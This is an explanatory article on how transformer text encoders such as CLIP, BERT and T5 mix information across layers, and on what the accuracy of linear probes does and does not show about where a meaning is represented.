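# The limits of linear probing for locating meaning in transformer text encoders

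## Text encoders, and three meanings of locating information

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other systems can use. Search engines compare these vectors to find passages with similar meanings, image generators use them to produce pictures, and some safety filters check them for signs of a harmful request. Widely used encoders are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer moves information between words and then reworks it. Training determines where in the stack a given meaning is represented, so researchers have to look for it afterwards, often by training simple classifiers on the encoder's internal vectors or by plotting those vectors.

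*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of safety filters for image generators, compares the prompt "A woman stands on the beach, facing the sea." with a version that adds "naked" before "woman". The first produces an ordinary beach scene, and the second produces a picture that many services want to block. Where in the encoder is the difference between the two prompts?

The question, taken literally, has a useless answer because the numbers differ almost everywhere. A more useful answer requires first describing the parts of the encoder, then stating the question more precisely.

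### The parts of an encoder

The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It adds a start token before every text and an end-of-sequence (EOS) token after it, according to the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the harmless beach prompt has 13 tokens and the unsafe one has 14.

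A lookup table maps each token to a starting vector, and CLIP adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the sequence. The model then has one vector per position. That vector's value after a given layer is called a hidden state.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For every position, each head takes a weighted average of information from the positions open to it, and the resulting vector is its head contribution at that position. The other part, the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before. Both add to it:

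state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The MLP block works on the sum of the first two terms. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

The base version of CLIP's text encoder has 12 layers with 8 heads each, and its vectors are 512 numbers long. The 14-token prompt therefore produces 168 hidden states and 1,344 head contributions, and "the difference" might be in any of them.

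### Three designs

In BERT, an encoder from Google, every position can draw on every other. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) trained it by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the model predict them from the context on both sides. BERT puts a classification token at the start of every text. Tasks about the whole text, such as judging sentiment, use that token's final state, while tasks about words, such as marking the answer to a question in a passage, use the final states of the other tokens. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the classification token's state is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model has been trained further on a task.

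Each token in T5's encoder can attend to the tokens before and after it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced the full model, which also has a decoder that generates text. Image generators that use T5 keep only the encoder and use its token states.

CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In "a cat and a dog", an example from *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024), information can pass from "cat" to "dog" but not the other way. Of the prompt's tokens, only the EOS token has a state that can draw on the whole text. CLIP's training projects this state from the top layer into a space shared with images, and pulls it towards the matching image and away from the others in a batch of 32,768 pairs.

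CLIP's developers kept the causal mask in its text encoder, though matching captions to images did not require it, so that they could start from an existing language model or add language modelling later. *DiT-Air* (2025) compared a causal CLIP with a bidirectional one and found them about equal at classification and retrieval, but an image generator produced better pictures and followed prompts more closely with the bidirectional version. The two versions also formed the vector for the whole text differently, so removing the mask may not explain all of the improvement.

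In CLIP, the attention mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the start token and the opening "A" have exactly the same hidden states in both beach prompts at every layer. In BERT or T5, the state at "A" may differ. Every position after "naked" may differ in CLIP, including "sea", because each later token can now draw on "naked" and has moved one place along, which changes its position vector. A change in the hidden state at "sea" is therefore poor evidence that information about nudity has reached that position.

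A state can draw on the whole text without encoding all of it. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) kept the final states of one word or phrase, replaced all the others with states from an empty prompt, and used an image generator to produce a picture from the result. With T5 as the encoder, the state at "dog" in "a green dog" produced a dog with no green in it. Across 15,950 pairs of words or phrases from the same prompt, information about one appeared in the picture of the other in only about 11% of cases. Some of those cases were mistakes, such as a pool table produced from the state at "pool" in "a pool by a table".

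Search needs one vector per text, so that a computer can compare millions of texts quickly. This vector, called a pooled embedding, comes either from a single token, as in CLIP, or from a calculation over all the tokens, such as an average. Sentence-embedding models are encoders trained to produce good pooled embeddings. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) retrained BERT so that sentences with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with ordinary BERT, while Sentence-BERT took about five seconds to compute the vectors and a hundredth of a second to compare them. This kind of search uses only the pooled embedding, so a distinction that the embedding doesn't preserve cannot affect the results.

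### What image generators receive

Many image generators use much more than the pooled embedding. Early versions of Stable Diffusion extend every prompt to 77 tokens with padding (filler tokens) and use all 77 of CLIP's final states. Kim and No (2026) point out in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that CLIP's training directly optimises only the EOS state, yet the generator also conditions on the other 76.

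Some newer generators use both kinds of output. In FLUX.1, T5's token states are the main text input, and a pooled CLIP embedding adds a global signal (*FullFlow*, 2026). The pooled embedding seems to do little. In *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) set it to zero in FLUX schnell, a fast version of the model. On prompts of 77 tokens, an automatic quality score barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.4, whereas removing T5's states lowered it to 2.4. The pooled embedding mattered somewhat more on prompts of 10 tokens, where removing it lowered the score from 6.2 to 4.5. Several recent generators omit the pooled embedding.

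Generators also differ in which encoder layers they use. *i1* (2026) uses the final layer of its encoder, and the encoders it tests include Qwen3, a language model built to generate text. *SeFi-Image* (2026) joins hidden states from several layers of a related model, Qwen3-VL. When a generator uses several layers, a probe on the last one would examine only part of what the generator receives.

In some image generators, meaning can still move between tokens after the text encoder has finished. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, text and image attend to each other, so the text states keep changing inside the generator, as *Padding Tone* (2025) explains. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the same kind of joint attention in Qwen-Image. Older versions of Stable Diffusion use the text states to form the image but don't change them.

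### Readable, computed, used

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen hidden states to predict a property of the text. It multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If the probe predicts the property well on texts outside its training data, the property is linearly decodable from those states. In *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) describe applying linear classifiers to token states, layer by layer, as the standard way to analyse pretrained language models.

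Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. Researchers typically plot texts along the first two directions and colour them by class to see whether, say, harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters.

Suppose a probe detects nudity in the state at "woman" after the fifth layer. The claim that the encoder locates nudity there could mean at least three things.

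Locating a property in a state could mean that the property is readable there, so that the state holds enough information for a probe to predict it. This is the weakest of the three claims and usually the easiest to establish. For example, the word "naked" is readable at its own position before the first layer runs, because the lookup table has a separate vector for that token.

A stronger claim is that the encoder computes the property there, meaning that some head or MLP block at that point combines information that was separate before. In CLIP, the state at "naked" is the same in "A naked woman" and "A naked flame" at every layer, because the next word cannot affect it. No probe at that position could tell the two phrases apart. The adjective and noun can first be combined at "woman" or "flame", and a probe that finds the combination in the EOS state may have found a copy. In T5, the combination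 could form at either the adjective or the noun.

The third claim is that the image generator, or whatever other system receives the state, depends on it for that property, so changing the state changes the output. A probe cannot establish this because it is a new component trained to extract whatever is there, and the generator may extract something else. Kaplan and colleagues chose interventions, deliberate changes to hidden states, for this reason. Their green dog example shows that the generator took no information about green from the state at "dog", but it does not show whether a probe could have found any there.

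Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, studied a case simple enough to distinguish the three meanings. They trained image generators from scratch on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle", with three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations. Some of the generators received a fixed random vector for each token plus a position signal, with no encoder to mix information between words. These generators could get the spatial relation only from the words that state it. One attention head in the generator took the relation from those words, and when the researchers blocked the head's access to them, accuracy on the spatial relation fell from 67% to 33%.

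In other generators, which received T5's states, masking the relation words had little effect, but masking the second shape word ("circle" in the example) lowered accuracy on shape, colour matching and spatial relation by 50%. T5's attention had carried the relation into the state at "circle", and the generators had learned to read it from that state. The researchers then subtracted the vector for one relation from that state and added the vector for another, at three times its strength. The objects moved to the new arrangement and kept their shapes and colours.

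So the relation is presumably readable at the words that name it, and it is certainly present at "circle". T5 moved it there somewhere in its layers, but an experiment on T5's output cannot show where. The generator relied mainly on "circle", and this reliance was brittle. Adding "the" before the second object reduced accuracy on the relation from 81% to 50% with T5, while the generator with random vectors stayed at about 85%.

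This is a toy task. In PixArt-Sigma, a larger pretrained generator, the same kind of masking suggested that relation words and object words both carry the layout. Still, how information is used seems to depend on both the encoder and the generator, because another generator trained on the same T5 states might have learned to take the relation from the relation words.

Tests of use can also mislead when several states carry the same information. Kim and No blanked parts of CLIP's output for 458 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a picture from its training data. They measured how closely the new image matched the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Blanking the EOS state, the one state that CLIP was trained to make informative, left the match at 0.95. Version 1.4 fills the unused places after the prompt with more EOS tokens. The causal mask lets these draw on the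 whole prompt, and *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that CLIP has no separate mask to keep padding empty. The padding states are therefore near-copies of the EOS state, and blanking them reduced the match to 0.07. *Padding Tone* found that in Stable Diffusion 2, where the padding no longer repeats the EOS token, the generator makes almost no use of the padding.

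## How attention and the residual stream mix tokens across layers

The padding after a CLIP prompt can hold nearly everything in the prompt because attention copies information from one position to another, and each of the encoder's 12 layers copies again from the previous layer's output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes exactly how a single layer does this copying in small language models, and the same algebra applies to text encoders.

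### One layer as a sum of vectors

The weights in an attention head's average are positive and add up to 1. They depend on how well the state at the receiving position matches the state at each source position, by a measure learned in training. Before averaging, the head multiplies each source state by its value-output matrix, which is fixed after training and determines which part of the state the head copies and what form the copy takes in the residual stream.

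Program code usually joins the outputs of all the heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running the heads separately and adding up their contributions. So, apart from a constant vector that is the same for every text:

attention output at position i = sum, over all heads h and source positions j, of [weight that h gives j at position i] × [value-output matrix of h] × [state at j]

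In the base version of CLIP, "woman" in "A naked woman stands on the beach, facing the sea." can attend to the start token, "A", "naked" and itself. With 8 heads, the attention output at "woman" is a sum of 32 vectors, 8 of which come from "naked". At the EOS token, the sum has 112 vectors. In the first layer, each source state is only a token vector plus a position vector, so the 8 vectors from "naked" are exactly what attention moves from that word to "woman". Each head projects the 512 numbers of the source state down to 64, so none of these vectors can carry the whole state.

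The sum divides up the encoder's output for this text but does not predict its output for a different one. Deleting "naked" would make the other weights in each head grow until they added up to 1 again, so the output would change by more than the loss of 8 vectors.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proves that the separate head contributions cannot be recovered once the layer has added them. For the base version of BERT, 704 numbers per token and layer remain undetermined. Measuring what a particular head contributes therefore requires recording its output before the addition, since a probe on the finished hidden state cannot identify which head supplied the information.

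### Why the sum stops tracing back to words

In the second layer the formula is still exact, but the state at "woman" now includes whatever the first layer copied there, so it no longer represents that word alone. Information about "naked" could reach "sea" directly in either layer, or a head in the first layer could copy it to "woman" and a head in the second could copy it from "woman" to "sea". In the second layer's sum, information that took this indirect route would count as coming from "woman".

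With attention alone, one could still list every route. Elhage and colleagues call two heads that act one after the other a virtual attention head, whose weights and matrix are the products of the two heads' weights and matrices. But the number of routes grows quickly with each layer, because information can either stay in place or pass through one of the 8 heads, giving 9 options. Two layers allow 81 combinations, and CLIP's 12 layers allow about 282 billion, before counting the different tokens that a route might pass through.

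The MLP blocks make even this list incomplete. An MLP block doesn't move information between tokens, but it applies a nonlinear function to a token's whole state, so its output for a sum of two vectors generally differs from the sum of its outputs for each. Once attention has added information from "naked" to the state at "woman", the MLP block can produce a vector there that neither word would have produced alone, and there is no unique way to divide that vector between the two words. Elhage and colleagues left MLP blocks out of most of their analysis and call this a major weakness of their work.

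Layer normalisation causes less trouble. It subtracts the average of a state's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is linear, and the division uses a single number for the whole state. A researcher who records that number while the model runs can rescale every term, and the sum remains exact. However, the number differs between positions and layers, so it is hard to compare the sizes of vectors that have passed through different layers. BERT normalises the residual stream itself after each addition. CLIP and T5 normalise only the copy that enters each block and leave the running sum unchanged.

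### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simpler calculation that covers the whole stack. Attention rollout uses only the attention weights, averaged over the heads in each layer. It assigns half of the total to attention and the other half to the residual path, the route by which a state passes through a layer unchanged:

mixing in one layer = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 × identity matrix

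The identity matrix represents every token keeping its own state. Multiplying the matrices for successive layers gives each input token's share in each hidden state.

Suppose a text has two tokens, each attends equally to both, and a token's new state is half residual and half attention output. After one layer, the token's own share of its state is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The second layer combines 0.75 of that state with 0.25 of the other token's state, which already contains a 0.25 share from the first token. The first token's share of its own state is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. This share falls to 0.5625 after three layers and 0.5001 after twelve, so the two states end up with practically the same composition.

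With a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its share stays at 1. The second token's share falls by a quarter at every layer, because none of its lost share comes back through the first token. It is 0.56 after two layers, 0.42 after three and 0.03 after twelve. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in models with such a mask unless one corrects for it. This matters for CLIP, whose text encoder uses a causal mask.

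"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout on a six-layer encoder without a mask, trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". The paper replaced each input token in turn with an unknown-word token, ranked the tokens by how much the prediction changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. For raw weights, the correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and fell to about zero in the middle layers, as one would expect if deeper states no longer stand for single words.

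Rollout's advantage over raw attention was much smaller in a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Abnar and Zuidema compared both methods' token rankings with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each token. Rollout had a correlation of only 0.13, against 0.09 for raw attention.

Rollout ignores most of the formula for a single layer. Because it omits the value-output matrices, it treats a head that gives a token a large weight as copying a lot from that token, even when the head copies almost nothing. It also counts two vectors that cancel each other as two contributions. Rollout leaves out the MLP blocks and layer normalisation too, and it assumes an even split between attention and the residual path, which later measurements contradicted.

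### Measuring the vectors instead of the weights

In BERT, some of the largest attention weights go to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, although earlier work had found that changing those weights barely affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained this by measuring the length of each vector that a head adds, rather than the weight alone. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the base version of BERT. For the separator, large weights went with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the heads drew little from it. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75, but their attention weights hardly depended on rarity.

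Another reason for caution about attention weights is that they may not be unique. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that when a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions, usually 64, infinitely many sets of weights can give exactly the same output. This affects many passages in a search engine, though not a 14-token beach prompt.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the measurement to the residual path and layer normalisation. For each token, it compared the length of the vector from all other tokens with the length of the vector from the token's own state. The table gives the average proportion from other tokens in a single layer, for BERT and for RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind.

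| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention, measured by vector length | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half assigned to the residual path (as in rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention and residual path, measured by vector length | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

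The same layers can appear almost entirely mixed or mostly unmixed, depending on what the measurement includes. The most complete measurement, in the last row, puts mixing at well under half of what rollout assumes. Individual values varied widely around the averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. Deeper models mixed less per layer, with 15% in BERT-large and 37% in a tiny version. The analysis excluded MLP blocks.

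Vector length can also mislead, because other vectors may cancel out a long one. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore scored each token's vector by how close it is to the layer's attention output, then multiplied the scores across layers as rollout does. They tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked words and measuring how much the prediction changed. Across BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, their method identified influential words better than rollout or the gradient methods they tried, most clearly on long reviews. It covers only attention, the residual path and normalisation.

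### How much of the original word remains

If a layer of BERT takes only 19% from other tokens, the last hidden state at a word's position might come mostly from that word. Brunner and colleagues tested this in two ways, and the results seem to conflict.

Researchers tested whether the input token could be recovered from the hidden state. Using 408 examples containing 21,723 tokens, they trained a linear map from BERT-base's hidden states back to its input vectors, then looked for the closest input vector in the same example. The examples averaged 58 tokens, so guessing would rarely succeed. Even in the last layer, this method found the right token 93% of the time. The input vectors included position as well as word identity, which may have made matching easier. Because the search covered only the tokens in one example, the test shows that a hidden state can be matched to its own input vector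 within that example, but not that the word could be identified from the full vocabulary.

Second, they measured how much a small change in each input token would alter a given hidden state, and expressed each token's influence as a share of the total. The token at the same position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had more influence in 30% of cases. Nearby words supplied most of the context, although distant ones became more important in later layers.

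The two results are compatible. To identify a token, a linear map needs only a trace that distinguishes it from its neighbours, which can remain as a small part of the state. With 58 tokens, a share of 10.7% is also about six times what the token would have if all contributed equally.

Across 12 layers, these results roughly agree with Kobayashi and colleagues' 2021 figures. If a state kept 81% of itself at each layer and never got anything back, about 8% would remain after 12 layers, which is not far from 10.7%. This calculation is rough because vector lengths are not literal shares. The first-layer figures differ a great deal, partly because the methods add up the context differently. Brunner and colleagues add the sizes of the individual influences, so two opposite influences both count. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors before measuring the length, so opposite vectors cancel. Brunner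 and colleagues' measure also includes the MLP blocks.

These studies date from 2019 to 2022 and mostly concern BERT, while more recent work tends to examine language models. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium into the original token vector and the contextual part that the network has added. It reports that the token vector keeps a length of about 3.1, while the added part grows from 6.3 near the start to 9.7 near the end. The two parts point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. If that angle holds near the end, the added part is large enough to cancel the token vector along its original direction. Some of the added part may still concern the word itself, because an MLP block can rework a token without any context.

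Information about a word may persist through the layers in a changed form. Brunner and colleagues saw signs of this in BERT. A map trained to identify tokens from the first layer's states was right less than 70% of the time on the last two layers, although a map trained on the last layer did much better there. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) looked up the vocabulary vector closest to each hidden state, without training a map, and found that the states could no longer be interpreted this way from about the eighth layer on.

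The amount of mixing varies by layer and by word. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) measures how evenly each position spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and notes that in language models this evenness often peaks in early layers, though Llama models can also mix heavily in the middle layers. The score uses only attention weights, so it can count a head as mixing even when the vectors that head copies are tiny. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that common or vague words need to absorb more from their context because they carry little information on their own. If so, a representation of the word alone would be harder to find at "the" than at "beach".

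### Why the states do not all become alike

In the two-token example, the states converge even though half of each one passes through unchanged. Without the residual path, they would become identical after one layer, since both would be the same average. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that, in networks made only of attention layers, the hidden states at all positions similarly approach one common vector, under a condition on the size of the weights. This is called rank collapse because a table of identical rows has a rank of 1, meaning it contains only one independent direction.

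The convergence is very fast. Dong and colleagues measure how far the states are from being identical, and their upper limit on this distance after each layer is proportional to the cube of the distance before it. If the other factors in the limit equalled 1, a distance of 0.5 would shrink to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. Averaging with fixed weights would converge more slowly. Attention weights depend on the states, so as the states become more alike, different positions also weight their sources more similarly, which speeds up the convergence.

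Dong and colleagues then ran 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet. With the residual path removed, the states collapsed rapidly in all three. The MLP blocks did little to stop this, although in the researchers' theory such blocks can slow the collapse. The researchers caution that removing the residual path gives trained MLP blocks inputs unlike those they received in training, so the experiment may understate their effect in an intact model.

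The residual path counteracts collapse by adding each token's previous state back after every attention step. Some information therefore passes through few attention layers or none. Dong and colleagues found that these short routes contributed most to performance in small transformers trained to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outline of a set of points. Routes through many attention layers did little better than guessing.

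Cirrincione proves a stronger result about exact collapse: for almost every input whose states do not already span all available directions, adding the attention output back to the states increases their rank, the number of independent directions they span. This does not require the MLP blocks, and layer normalisation preserves the rank. But states can have full rank because of tiny differences while still pointing in almost exactly the same direction, and a probe or an image generator may be unable to use differences that small.

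Near-collapse occurs in practice. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found that in GPT-2 Medium many token states, though not all, came to point in the same direction. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) shows that, before training, the strength of the residual path and the scale of the initial weights together determine whether collapse happens, so a residual path alone does not guarantee distinct states.

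Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) report the broadest recent measurement in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*. They compared 21 pretrained models built to generate text: six transformers, nine state-space models (which pass information along the text through a running memory) and six hybrids. For each layer, they calculated the effective rank of the token states, which counts the directions the states spread over, giving less weight to directions they barely use. If the states spread equally over ten directions, the effective rank is ten.

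On 2,000-token inputs from seven datasets, the six transformers kept an average of 87.3% of their peak diversity at the final layer, compared with 55.2% for state-space models and 56.1% for hybrids. Training seems to account for much of the transformers' result. When Hoang and colleagues replaced many of the learned weights with random ones, the transformers' average output diversity fell from 0.42 to between 0.07 and 0.23, on a scale with a maximum of 1. One of the six, Qwen2.5-32B, kept only 63.2% of its peak, and its output diversity rose under one of the three random settings.

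*ShiftRAG* (2026) found that in language models used as encoders for search (Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), the states of different tokens became more alike with depth and concentrated in fewer directions, particularly in late layers. GritLM, a version of Mistral trained both to generate text and to produce search vectors, showed this effect more strongly than Mistral itself. These results are in some tension with Hoang and colleagues' finding that an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 kept 89.5% of its peak diversity, though the two studies used different texts, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study measured CLIP or T5, and CLIP's training on its EOS state could lead to a different pattern at the other positions.

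### What the state at a word's position contains

High diversity means that the token states remain different from one another, but each may still contain information from other words, since two states can be different mixtures of the same words. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling these vectors token embeddings, the usual name, partly because they believe the residual stream often has directions dedicated to information about other tokens.

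In T5, a single position often represents more than its own token. Kaplan and colleagues also generated images from the individual pieces of "pelican" and found that the state at the middle piece, "lic", was enough to produce an image of the bird, while the states at "pe" and "an" were not. Since "lic" does not mean pelican, T5 must have combined the pieces at that position. Their 11% figure for separate words and phrases suggests that T5 combines information across them much less often, at least for information that the image generator uses.

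Researchers therefore have to measure how much information a hidden state has taken from neighbouring tokens for each encoder, layer and kind of word. Brunner and colleagues criticise earlier probing studies for skipping this measurement and treating the hidden state at a position as if it were the word there. In the beach prompt, a probe that detects nudity at "woman" could be relying entirely on information that attention copied from "naked".

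## What the accuracy of a linear probe shows

Suppose a linear probe on the hidden state at the token "woman" classifies unseen prompts by whether they contain nudity, with 95% accuracy. The hidden states contribute to that accuracy, but so do the probe, the labels and the choice of test prompts. How well the result shows where the encoder represents nudity depends on how much each of these contributed.

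For a yes-or-no property, the probe calculates:

probability of yes = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of learned weights, w · h is the weighted sum, and b sets the threshold. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the total into a probability. A probe on the 512-number states of CLIP's base version has 513 parameters, consisting of 512 weights and b. With several classes, each class has its own weights, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

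Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). With logarithms to base 2, the loss on one example is 1 bit if the correct label is given a probability of 50%, about 0.01 bits if it is given 99%, and 6.6 bits if it is given 1%.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave these classifiers their name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They worked with image classifiers, whose last step is itself a linear classifier, so a linear probe measured how close each layer had come to the form that step needs. A linear probe's loss is also convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The probe's accuracy still depends on the researcher's choices. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026)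 lists several, including regularisation (a penalty on large weights), early stopping and the split between training and test data.

### Why a weighted sum can find meaning

A weighted sum can recover a lot of information from a transformer's states, even though the transformer applies many nonlinear steps. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) attributes this to the architecture. An attention head copies information through its value-output matrix, and a language model chooses its next word by multiplying the final state by another matrix. A matrix can pick up only weighted sums of the state, so these components can read a property in many different texts only if it lies along directions that stay the same from text to text.

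Their theorem covers language models that generate text, and it assumes much of what one would want it to prove. Its premise is that a linear component can already read a property, and its conclusion is that a fixed set of directions represents that property. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, using an MLP instead of the usual linear output layer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same states reached about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in some runs, where the model had arranged the numbers in a circle. So when the component that uses the states is nonlinear, training can produce states that a linear probe cannot read.

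CLIP is trained to match captions with images using a linear projection of the EOS state, so the argument should extend to whatever CLIP uses for that matching. The argument is weaker for properties that only determine where a head attends, because attention weights come from comparing two states. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer another explanation and test it on encoders as well as language models. They treat a sentence as a set of words in roles. "The actor will see the chef" has "actor" as subject, "see" as verb and "chef" as object. Their formula for the sentence's vector is:

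vector ≈ M × (sum, over all roles, of [word vector ⊗ role vector]) + constant

The symbol ⊗ stands for multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and M is a learned matrix. If no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, each role has a matching "unbinding" vector. Multiplying the sum in brackets by the unbinding vector for "subject" cancels the other roles and leaves the vector for "actor". This operation is linear, so a linear probe can do it.

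The formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors of three embedding models, including ModernBERT, and over 60% in three language models. Probes that Zhang and McCoy calculated from the fitted formula performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way. All the sentences followed one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, so the formula may fit ordinary prompts much less well.

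### Labels that mean nothing

A linear probe can also fit labels that have nothing to do with the text. Three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, have eight possible yes-or-no labellings, and a straight line can produce every one of them. With four points, a line can produce 14 of the 16. Thomas Cover's counting theorem, from 1965, gives the number for N points in n dimensions:

labellings a linear probe can fit = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n)]

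C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The points must be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line.

Each BERT-base state has 768 numbers. A linear probe with a threshold can fit every labelling of 769 points in a space of that size, so a researcher could label 700 prompts by tossing a coin and still train a probe to 100% accuracy on them. The probe can fit exactly half of all labellings of 1,538 points, and fewer than one in 10^20 of the labellings of 2,000 points.

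A probe trained on coin-toss labels will be right only about half the time on unseen prompts, which is why the definition of "decodable" requires unseen texts. Alain and Bengio warned that probe measurements become meaningless when there are so many features that the probe overfits, and they suggested using fewer features. Saurez and colleagues left ordinary trained probes out of one comparison because those probes tended to overfit. Their datasets had four to six classes with at most 60 sentences in each.

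Testing a probe on new texts does not rule out memorisation if those texts share words with the training texts, because the probe can memorise a label for each word and reuse it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorise in this way, using part-of-speech probes on ELMo, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. For their control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag the same in every sentence, so "run" might always be tagged as a comma. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and having memorised its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

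| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but they differ greatly in how well they memorise. Even the linear probe gives the right arbitrary tag to 71% of words, so some of its 97.2% accuracy on the real tags may come from memorisation. The control score does not show how much, because a probe that can memorise may not rely on memorisation when the state contains more useful information.

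In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often mistagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe found separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in the encoder's state and combined them itself, which would mean that it computed a property the encoder had not.

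*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves memorising words. It adds that a lookup table is the best possible solution to the control task, which makes the task unlike any real linguistic one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether a control score can be attributed to the probe alone, since random tags are easier to learn from a state that clearly preserves the word's identity.

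Control tasks remain useful if researchers match them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a language model's written reasoning will lead it to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early positions worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For probes that detect harmful prompts, researchers often need to control for wording instead.

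### Neighbouring words

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the states encode the property. But the random tags depend only on each word, so they cannot rule out that the probe uses the surrounding words.

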